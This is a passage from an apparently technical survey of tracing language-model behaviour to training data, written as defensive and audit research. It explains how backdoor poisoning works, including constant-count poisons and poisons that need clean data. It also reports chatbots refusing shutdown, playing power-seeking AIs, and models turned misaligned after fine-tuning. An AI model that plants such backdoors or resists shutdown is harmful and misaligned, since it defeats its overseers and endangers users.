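TracIn did best when it measured the logit of the wrong answer. Its ranking score was 0.872, and it flagged only 0.1% of the decoys. When it measured the loss on the whole response, its score fell to 0.481. Removing the top tenth of the ranking and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5% and barely changed accuracy on clean questions.

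### Finding a query

Tracing poisoned data requires an input that sets off the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never produce one. Logs of real use may contain one, since an attacker has to use the trigger to benefit from the backdoor.

Hammoudeh and Lowd search a collection of inputs for those with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. For each input, they subtract the median GAS score from all its scores and divide by a measure of spread that ignores outliers. They then rank the inputs by, for example, their tenth-highest rescaled score. A normal prediction tends to depend a little on many training examples, while an attacked one has a group of poisons with scores far above the rest. This method ranked the attacked inputs almost perfectly on the backdoors and the film reviews. On the poisoned images, where each trial had one attacked input,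 that input's average rank was better than 1.25. The collection contained an attacked input in every trial.

Keenan and colleagues also look for suspicious inputs but don't need the training data. They start with a small trusted set of examples that the model is known to process normally, and make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy, they record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's own prediction as the new input's label. The new input's score is the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted examples.

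If the model recognizes an aeroplane by its wings, an altered copy that is worse at detecting wings will do worse on all the aeroplanes together. An image that the model calls an aeroplane because of a trigger won't follow the same pattern, so its correlation will be low. The underlying covariance is approximately

$$g_i^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_t ,$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the loss on the trusted examples, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the copies stray from the original weights. This is an influence function with damping, applied to trusted examples instead of training ones.

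On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the method's AUC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested, including the two that defeated most representation-based detectors. For images, Keenan and colleagues used a score that rises as the attack's success rate falls and drops as clean accuracy falls. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5% poisoning, their method averaged 0.93 and the next best averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoning, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

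The image ratings are probably too high, because Keenan and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the highest rating. An auditor can't do this without knowing which inputs contain the trigger. The method also flags suspicious inputs without tracing them to the poisoned training examples. An auditor who has the training data could use a flagged input as a query for GAS or another tracer.

### A few hundred poisons in a growing dataset

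A larger dataset may not dilute a poisoning attack. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data, according to the summary in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). But the same paper also cites a study of human preference data in which a general backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

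If the number of poisoned documents stays constant, screening becomes much harder as the dataset grows. Suppose a screen catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. With a million documents, the auditor has to check about 1,250, of which one in five is poisoned. With a billion, she has to check about a million, of which one in 4,000 is poisoned. The poisoned documents may also be too few to form a visible cluster or dominant direction, which some methods look for.

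Tracing should degrade less, because it depends more on how much the poisons stand out for a particular query than on their share of the data. The poisoned film reviews made up only 0.07% of their dataset, and GAS still ranked them almost perfectly. But that dataset had only 67,000 short sentences, and one with a billion documents would contain more clean examples that could resemble the query by chance.

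### Poisons that need clean data to work

Clarke and colleagues found that some poisoned training data has almost no effect until it is mixed with clean data. They told the language model Qwen3 8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 training examples contained no German words, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, a copy fine-tuned on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

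Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 poisons alone for as many steps still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisons without clean data produced at most 4%. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect.

A small image classifier behaved similarly. The poisons were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The classifier learned to label patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but misclassified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised that figure to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

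Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisons, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the unusual behaviour. It attributes the behaviour to the task, which an ordinary chat prompt doesn't contain. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger as the only explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the behaviour that appears on a triggered chat prompt is

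$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)} .$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If $q=1$ and the constants take their illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=0.03$, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76.

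The formula also shows why scoring examples one at a time can mislead. Removing one clean example from the full mixture lowers $L$ by about $9\times10^{-8}$. Multiplying that by all 100,000 clean examples gives a predicted fall of less than 0.01, but removing them all lowers $L$ by 0.73. The clean examples are interchangeable, so each one looks irrelevant even though the backdoor depends on there being many of them. A poisoned example has about 400 times the individual effect of a clean one, so a good tracer might still find the poisons, but it would not reveal that the clean data was half of the cause.

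Removing suspected examples from the full dataset and retraining is a safer way to check them than fine-tuning a fresh model on them alone. The fine-tuning check is common, but here it would miss the poisons because the behaviour wouldn't appear. Similarly, an auditor approving a new batch of data should test it mixed with the data it will join. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before combining data from several sources, but they haven't tested this precaution.

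## Tracing unwanted behaviour in language models to its training data

Most unwanted behaviour in language models has no known cause in the training data, unlike a planted backdoor. If a chatbot objects to being shut down, the responsible text could be spread over many of the billions of documents in its pretraining data, the text from the first and longest stage of training. An auditor can check whether retrieved documents caused the behaviour only by reading them or by training another model on different data.

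### Influence in small and large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries were responses from a larger chatbot. For each response, they searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for the ones that made it more likely. The table describes one highly ranked passage per model for each of four queries.

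| Response | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to consent to a shutdown | News about a government with "no right to continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks why the crew has to leave |
| Rejects a deal that trades safety for helpfulness | A comment on parody containing "a race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives |
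| Plans to make as many paperclips as possible | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times | An article about AI systems that resist human intervention |
| Solves a word problem about selling clips | A court document about the clips on an elevator cable | A calculation of how many friends four girls have on average |

The smaller model's passages shared words with the response, while the larger model's passages shared its theme. For simple facts, however, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

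Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalize more abstractly. Their examples are striking, but the researchers chose which ones to print, and they set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, treating them as spurious without establishing whether they were errors. A test with translated queries is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the passages. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown response, translated the query into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the passages' influence. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

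No single passage explained any of these responses. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the passage in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores were plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. For famous quotations, by contrast, the top results contained the quotation itself.

For the shutdown response, the most influential training passages for the largest model were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines. For two responses in which the chatbot played a power-seeking AI, they were almost all articles about the dangers of advanced AI. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the chatbot was imitating such text rather than planning. But they analysed pretrained models, not the fine-tuned chatbot that gave the responses, so their results help explain why a model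 could produce such responses but not why the chatbot still gave them after fine-tuning.

### Word order

The most influential training passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test whether order mattered, Grosse and colleagues invented a country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote passages about him and measured each one's influence on a query that gave the office and asked for the name.

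Passages that put the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. Those that put the name first had much less, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For a query translating English into Mandarin, a passage of English sentences followed by their translations had an influence of 0.116. Swapping the order lowered it to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

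The researchers suggest that a model uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. If so, learning to predict the office from the name would change different weights from those that produce the name. An auditor's influence search may therefore miss some passages that contain the relevant information. However, the scores describe small changes around the final weights, so a model could still learn to connect the name-first and office-first orders in ways the method doesn't capture.

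### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of influence function to compare how models answer factual questions and solve simple mathematical problems. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They tested each model on 40 factual questions and 40 problems on arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

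A document that strongly influenced one slope problem tended to influence others too, even though the numbers differed. The same held for three of the four combinations of model and task. Factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another. For the slope problems, the most influential 0.002% of documents often included the method for finding a slope, written as a formula or as code. Code was heavily overrepresented among the documents that most helped the mathematical answers and among those that most harmed them.

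The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to mathematical problems almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures instead of looking up answers. The evidence supports this for the simple problems they tested, which the models could already solve reliably. The gap between 55% and 30% is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because the two models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions.

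An auditor investigating faulty reasoning should search the training data for the faulty method rather than the wrong answer. She can also run several failures of the same kind as separate queries and look for documents that rank highly for all of them. Such a document may be the source of a shared procedure. The usual advice to treat recurring documents as probable outliers applies when the queries are unrelated.

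Ruis and colleagues tested their influence scores by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential documents and fine-tuning again lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity. Nobody has repeated that test on these models' pretraining data, which would require training them again from scratch.

### Passages that state a fact

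An auditor who asks where a model got a fact might want documents that state the fact, or the documents that made the model give that answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that these are often different documents.

TrackStar is a method for tracing the answers of a language model with 8 billion parameters to the 160 billion tokens of web text it was trained on. It compares compressed, normalized gradients, and its curvature correction also reduces the weight of what the queries have in common. Without this reduction, many of the top results matched the question only in its form.

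One test used 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, only 2.5 of the sentences stated a given fact. Chang and colleagues scored each method by how highly it ranked a sentence that states the fact, and by how much the probability of the correct answer rose when the finished model took one more training step on a retrieved sentence.

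BM25, a standard text-search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, was best at finding sentences that state the fact, even though it doesn't use the model. TrackStar was best at finding sentences that raised the probability of the answer. Many of its top results didn't state the fact but supported the type of relation, a common answer or a name. The two kinds of result became more alike with larger models and more training text.

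The extra training step measures the effect a sentence would have on the model now, which may differ from its effect during pretraining. A model that has already learned a fact may gain little from training on it again, so this second measure could underrate some sentences that originally taught the fact.

The experiment also shows how much a tracing method's score can depend on the number of candidates. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when given about 300 candidate sentences per fact, but only 0.001 when given all 19.6 million sentences. (Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the position of the first correct result, so 1 is perfect.) An auditor should be wary of any tracing method that has only been tested on a small pool.

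### Insecure code and harmful answers

Emergent misalignment is a harder case, because the training data and the unwanted behaviour seem to have nothing in common. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models began to give malicious advice and say that AI should enslave humans. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this, nor did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a class.

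In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could link training examples to misaligned answers that a text search would not connect, such as a careless file permission and a remark about enslaving humans. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code from the original experiment. They then asked general questions of two models fine-tuned on the insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, and kept only the clearly misaligned answers. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

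The table gives the AUC for separating insecure examples from secure ones (0.5 is chance). The "before" column repeats the calculation with the gradients of the original models, which had not been trained on the insecure code.

| Model that supplies the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
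| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

The Mistral result is strong evidence that gradients can link texts with no obvious connection. The Qwen result is only slightly better than chance. The last row is more troubling than a failure to transfer between models. Its AUC of 0.247 is as far from chance as 0.753, but in the wrong direction, because secure code tended to score higher. An auditor who relied on that ranking would have wrongly blamed the secure code.

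It is also unclear how much of the similarity has to do with harm, because fine-tuning on insecure code changes a model's gradients on that code, whatever else the model learns. Repeating the comparison with the fine-tuned model's harmless answers would help settle this. If insecure code scored just as high with those answers, the AUC would mostly show which code the model had trained on.

The experiment began with two known sets of equal size. An auditor would more likely face a mixture of code, chats and mathematics in which the harmful part is unlabelled. Defences that look for a trigger or a cluster of poisoned examples would help little, because emergent misalignment in its usual form has neither.

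### Filtering a fine-tuning dataset

Reddy and colleagues next applied gradient similarity to Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning language models, with no planted fault. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals even if none of the data looks harmful. The researchers compared every example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that was most similar, and fine-tuned several models on the rest.

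They then attacked each model with harmful requests followed by a string of characters optimized to make it comply. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. The content judge was a language model that rated how unsafe each example looked. The earlier gradient filter, by He and colleagues (2024), compares each example with both safe and unsafe responses.

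| Examples removed | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Worst 20% by content judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Worst 20% by earlier gradient filter | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| Worst 20% by new gradient filter | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The new filter did best on all four models, and scores on general knowledge, coding and mathematics mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models. The success rate of a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, also fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. Unlike the code experiment, this one included retraining, so it shows that removing the selected group makes models safer against these attacks. The gradients came from one Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, yet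 the filtered data helped models from three families.

The comparison with the content judge is less fair than it looks. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of almost every mathematics, science and simple coding subset. Such uniform rates would be expected if it rated nearly all of those examples as safe and the software filled the 20% quota by drawing at random from the ties. If so, about three-quarters of what the judge removed was chosen at random.

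Results for other quotas support this reading. On the smaller Llama model, the judge did best when it removed 10% of the data, which lowered attack success to 35.0%. The gradient filter did best at 20%, lowering attack success to 30.3%, so its lead over the judge was about 5 points instead of 9. Removing 40% by gradient similarity gave an attack success of 39.0%, slightly above the 38.0% for unfiltered data, so removing more data isn't necessarily safer.

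It is unclear what the removed examples have in common. In one mathematics subset, examples with a Python error message were removed 1.71 times as often as average. In another subset, simple requests to write a Python function were removed 1.74 times as often as average, while problems that involved algebraic manipulation tended to stay. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and speculate that short, direct answers teach a model to comply immediately. Removing only the examples with error messages and retraining would test one of these patterns directly.

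The filter also removed about 40% of two subsets designed to teach safe behaviour, including some refusals of harmful requests. Those examples may have scored highly because they share topics with the unsafe responses. An auditor who read the list would be unlikely to guess that removing refusals could contribute to an improvement, though the gain might have come entirely from removing the other examples.

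The experiment used one set of unsafe responses as its target and measured general safety, so it doesn't show that the method could trace a specific fault such as flattery. Three of the four models had fewer than 2 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was much harder to attack from the start, and removing random data accounted for almost half of its improvement on the first attack.

### Personas in the pretraining data

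One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model learns about villains, manipulators and cynics during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples makes it act like one of them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) investigates what kind of text these personas come from.

They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and made comparison models with good advice on the same subjects. The harmful advice led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the good advice. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. For each feature $i$, they measured the change

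$$\Delta_i=Z_i^{\text{mis}}-Z_i^{\text{align}},$$

where $Z_i$ is the feature's average activation on a fixed set of prompts in the misaligned or the aligned model. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's rules became more active. Features for refusals and empathetic language became less active.

To check whether a feature mattered, the researchers artificially increased it in an aligned model. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, made the model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. Most features had no such effect, including many that looked relevant from their descriptions, and a feature's change $\Delta_i$ didn't predict how strong its effect would be.

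Finally, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the 23 features that had an effect. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. These resemble the science fiction and AI-risk articles that influence functions found for the shutdown and power-seeking responses, but the evidence is different, because a document that activates a feature in the finished model may not have helped to create that feature. The pretraining data of the four models is also private, so the documents came from a public substitute.

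Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the documents they had found, after tidying each one and adding a suitable user prompt. This didn't produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had a language model write new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents. Training on those raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent answers. When the prompts and responses were inspired by random documents instead, the misalignment rate for the same model was 4.0%.

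The subject of a document therefore matters, but it isn't enough. The new responses differed from the originals in format and in their machine-written style, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also tests the documents only in fine-tuning, after the model has already learned about villains. Removing them before pretraining could have a different effect, but the researchers couldn't afford to test this.

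### Retrieval by meaning

The persona study retrieved documents by what they activate inside a model and did not estimate the effect of training on them. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has a similar kind of retrieval built in. Its report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a layer of human-readable concepts just before the output. The developers labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts from a library of over 33,000, and trained the model to route its predictions through those concepts. Each output score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder.

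For any part of a response, the system can show which input tokens and concepts contributed to it and retrieve similar training data. A developer can then weaken a concept, without retraining, and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a concept for mockery contributed to a cruel joke. If weakening that concept removes the cruelty, this is good evidence that the concept helped cause it, but not that the retrieved jokes taught the model to be cruel.

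Retrieval by meaning is still a sensible first step, because the results are easy to read and show what sort of text the model associates with its answer. It is likely to fail to trace a remark about enslaving humans to insecure code, because the two don't resemble each other. It is also likely to miss false facts, as it did with the corrupted science answers. Influence scores can in principle handle both cases, but the Qwen results show that they can be unreliable in practice.

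### What individual tokens can reveal

Attributing a model's output to words in the prompt is useful when something in the prompt, such as a backdoor trigger, sets off the behaviour. Emergent misalignment appears in response to open questions that contain no such cue, so the attribution scores would highlight ordinary words. They might show that the model responded to the word "goals", but not why its stated goals sounded malicious.

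Scores for tokens inside the training examples can be more informative, especially when the fault is a few words long. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 900 clean examples and 100 planted ones that contained a false fact. When a model repeated a false claim about the symbol for silver, between 72% and 94% of TracIn's top ten examples were planted. For a false claim about Canada, the range was 58% to 91%. TracIn had done far worse on their backdoor, which changed the sentiment of a whole response.

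Toxic language is an intermediate case. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to find the documents that made a small language model toxic. Leaving out the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

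The document scores had mixed together common function words, odd tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues separated them by subtracting the gradients of non-toxic queries and looking for clusters of high-scoring tokens. They then discouraged the model from learning those clusters, which made up about 2% of the tokens. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. A high-ranking document may therefore contain only one harmful sentence, and deleting all of it can waste useful text.

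The subtraction works like the paired sentences used to trace grammatical patterns. An auditor could apply it to other behaviours by writing a harmless answer to the same prompt. For insecure code, token scores would probably mark the vulnerable line. That would confirm which part of the example was insecure, but it would not explain why learning to write it made the model hostile in conversation. If a slant is spread over a whole dataset, there may be no single line to mark.

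### Rankings and reusable rules

Matlin and colleagues argue that training data attribution should also identify a property that explains its ranking of training examples, because the ranking applies to only one training run, while the property can become a rule for selecting other data. Developers would test that rule on a new dataset against methods that need less computation, such as a simple text classifier. Each method would get the same total computing budget, and the rule's budget would include the computation used to discover it.

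A text's past influence on a model can differ from its value for further training. Text that taught a model an ability may add nothing once the model has it, while other text becomes useful only after the model has learned the basics. Tracing a behaviour to training data also involves five separate questions: which data contributed, what explains its contribution, whether that explanation predicts new results, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shapes the model's internal computation. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the others.

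By that standard, the Tulu 3 experiment shows that removing the group helped but not why, since the patterns in error messages and short answers remain guesses. The persona study has a plausible explanation, but its best test of that explanation relied on text rewritten by a language model. The toxicity work goes furthest because it identified a property and successfully acted on it. However, the larger models were trained on the same text the tokens came from, so it is unclear whether the property would carry over to another dataset.

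The paper reports no new experiments, but it says its argument would be refuted if rules derived from attribution failed to beat selectors that need less compute, when both are given the same amount. The claim that a ranking is useful for only one training run already looks too strong, because one ranking of the Tulu 3 data, computed with a very small model, improved several larger models. No one knew why it worked, but that may be enough for a developer who only wants a safer model.

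An auditor has more reason than someone choosing future training data to want an explanation of what the high-scoring examples have in common. If she can report only that 188,000 examples scored highly, the developer can delete them but can't tell whether next month's data has the same fault. If she can name a property, such as "responses that continue after a failed tool call", the developer can look for it in the next dataset and test by retraining whether it causes the behaviour. She also needs to know which data caused the behaviour in the past, which matters less to someone choosing future data. A document can be responsible for a model's behaviour even if adding another copy of it today would change nothing.

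## Computing and storage costs at scale

The easiest way to compare how much computation explanation methods need is to count passes through the network. A forward pass computes an output from an input, and a backward pass then computes a gradient. Reddy and colleagues note that a backward pass normally takes about twice as much work as a forward pass. Computing one gradient requires both, so it takes about as much work as three forward passes.

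In the table, F is a forward pass, G is a gradient (forward and backward pass together) and $n$ is the number of training examples.

| Method | Work done once | What to store | Work for each further query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient or Grad-CAM | None | Nothing | 1 G |
| Integrated gradients | None | Nothing | Usually 20 to 300 G |
| LIME | None | Nothing | Up to thousands of F |
| Exact SHAP with $d$ features | None | Reference inputs | At least $2^d$ F |
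| Nearest neighbours | $n$ F | One vector per example | 1 F and an index search |
| Representer points | $n$ F and refitting the last layer | One vector and its weights per example | 1 F and $n$ short dot products |
| Gradient similarity | $n$ G | One compressed gradient per example | 1 G and $n$ dot products |
| TracIn with $k$ checkpoints | $kn$ G | $k$ compressed gradients per example | $k$ G and $kn$ dot products |
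| Influence functions, gradients recomputed | Estimating the curvature | The curvature estimate | $n+1$ G |
| Influence functions, gradients stored | $n$ G and estimating the curvature | Compressed gradients and curvature | 1 G and $n$ dot products |
| Datamodels with $m$ models | $m$ training runs | The $m$ models | $m$ F and a regression |

Feature attribution needs no computation in advance, but the auditor has to run it again for every output. Explaining each token of a 200-token answer with 100 steps of integrated gradients takes 20,000 gradients. Exact SHAP with 20 features takes about a million forward passes, so in practice software tests only a sample of the feature combinations. An audit that needs many heatmaps can therefore take as much compute as one that searches the training data. At 100 steps each, heatmaps for 9,400 inputs take about as many gradients as one pass over the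 939,343 examples of Tulu 3.

Nearest-neighbour search takes about a third of the computation of gradient similarity, and a good index can find the closest vectors without comparing the query with all of them. Computing a gradient for every training example takes about as much computation as one more pass of training over the whole dataset. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this often costs more than a million dollars for the pretraining data of a large language model.

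### Making curvature affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For BERT, Pezeshkpour and colleagues put its size at about 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes), so nobody stores it. Older software estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient by repeating a calculation up to thousands of times, and each repetition takes about as much computation as a gradient.

Using only the last layer makes the matrix small. Doing so hardly changed the rankings for BERT, but it missed nearly all the memorized images in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.

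K-FAC keeps the other layers but simplifies their curvature. A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights, so its part of the Hessian has $(MP)^2$ entries. K-FAC replaces this with two small matrices. One is $M\times M$ and describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other is $P\times P$ and does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Software can invert each of them separately. EK-FAC also re-estimates the strength of the curvature in each of the $MP$ resulting directions, using actual gradients. The storage, relative to the layer's own weights, is

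$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac MP+\frac PM+1 .$$

For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the approximation takes about 12 million numbers, or 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. The exact matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that EK-FAC matched the accuracy of an older iterative method and was orders of magnitude faster. Both were measured against the proximal Bregman response function, so the comparison shows that the approximation is good, but not that influence functions predict the results of retraining. EK-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, and the paper applies it only to the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of a transformer's weights.

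### Avoiding repeated gradient passes

Once computing the curvature is manageable, most of the computation goes into the gradients of the training examples. These gradients are too large to store, so a simple program recomputes all of them for each query.

One remedy is to filter the text first. Grosse and colleagues sometimes kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this biases the results by discarding passages related in theme but not in wording.

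Query batching avoids that bias. A training passage's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the program can compute it once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. The queries' gradients have to fit in memory together, and Grosse and colleagues compressed them enough to hold hundreds at a time with negligible error. Batching reduces the computation per query, but queries added later require another pass through the training passages.

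To answer later questions without recomputing the training gradients, an auditor has to store them in compressed form. Random projection multiplies a gradient of billions of numbers by a random matrix, which reduces it to a few thousand numbers and approximately preserves dot products between gradients. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) compared rankings from compressed and uncompressed gradients on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.955 with 8,192 numbers per example and rose only to 0.974 with 65,536.

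The difficulty is the random matrix itself. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a projection to about 4,000 numbers, it would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra, the method that Choe and colleagues introduced, avoids this by using the structure of the gradient. In a linear layer, the gradient is a sum over tokens of $b_ta_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $b_t$ is the gradient at its output. Projecting the two vectors before multiplying them gives the same result as projecting the finished gradient from both sides:

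$$P\Big(\sum_t b_ta_t^\top\Big)Q^\top=\sum_t(Pb_t)(Qa_t)^\top .$$

The two small matrices $P$ and $Q$ take up about 1 gigabyte over the whole model, and the program never forms the full gradient.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text. They estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU to process 256 queries if it had to recompute the gradients. At the speeds they measured, LoGra would take about 59 hours to store the gradients and less than two hours to compare them with the queries. At their price of $4 per GPU-hour, LoGra would cost roughly $240 and EK-FAC $45,000. The stored gradients take up 3.5 terabytes, which costs about $77 a month at their storage price.

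In smaller tests that compared its estimates with the results of retraining, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC. Accuracy can fall much more if the auditor compresses the gradients further to save space.

### Rank-one factors

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress LoGra's output further. For each layer, LoGra stores a grid of numbers, such as 32 by 32. LoRIF approximates the grid by one column times one row, $uv^\top$, and stores only those, so 1,024 numbers become 64. The dot product of two such grids is

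$$(u_i\cdot u_t)\,(v_i\cdot v_t),$$

which the program can compute without rebuilding either one. For the curvature, LoRIF keeps only the strongest directions.

On GPT-2, one column and one row captured only 30% to 38% of each grid's squared size, but keeping only these lets the auditor start from a much larger grid for the same storage. The next table compares methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 233,000 passages. Accuracy is the linear datamodeling score on random halves of the data. The last column gives the time for a batch of 487 queries after set-up.

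| Method | Accuracy | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, 32 columns and rows | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, large grid | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGra, medium grid | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, one column and row, larger grid | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s |
| LoRIF, one column and row, smaller grid | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
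| LoGra, small grid | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| Gradient dot product, large grid | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s |

At equal accuracy, LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGra's storage. But at low-storage settings, both methods reach only around a third of EK-FAC's accuracy. An auditor with one batch of questions about a model this small could reasonably choose EK-FAC and wait 27 hours, including set-up.

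The gradient dot product does badly despite using the same grid as the best LoGra setting, so most of LoGra's accuracy here comes from the curvature correction. The gain is far larger than Pezeshkpour and colleagues or Nautival found, so it is risky to drop curvature because of one favourable experiment. The correction may also explain why grid size matters so much in this table when Kachler and colleagues lost little by projecting. Their scores use no curvature, and a few thousand numbers may be enough to preserve dot products but too few to describe the curvature well. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, likewise reports that keeping more of each gradient improved agreement with retraining on three language models but increased running times.

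Repeated retraining took too much compute for larger models, so Li and colleagues instead took one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the response became. On OLMo 3 7B, LoRIF scored 0.99% with 647 GiB of storage, while LoGra scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB. The result favours LoRIF, but this test gives weaker evidence than retraining about what originally caused the response.

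Set-up on one GPU took 72 hours for LoRIF and 68 for LoGra. LoRIF searches faster, but it would take 47 batches of 1,000 queries to make up the four-hour difference. Most audits need far fewer queries, so set-up time and disk space should matter more to an auditor than search speed.

### Using less of the network

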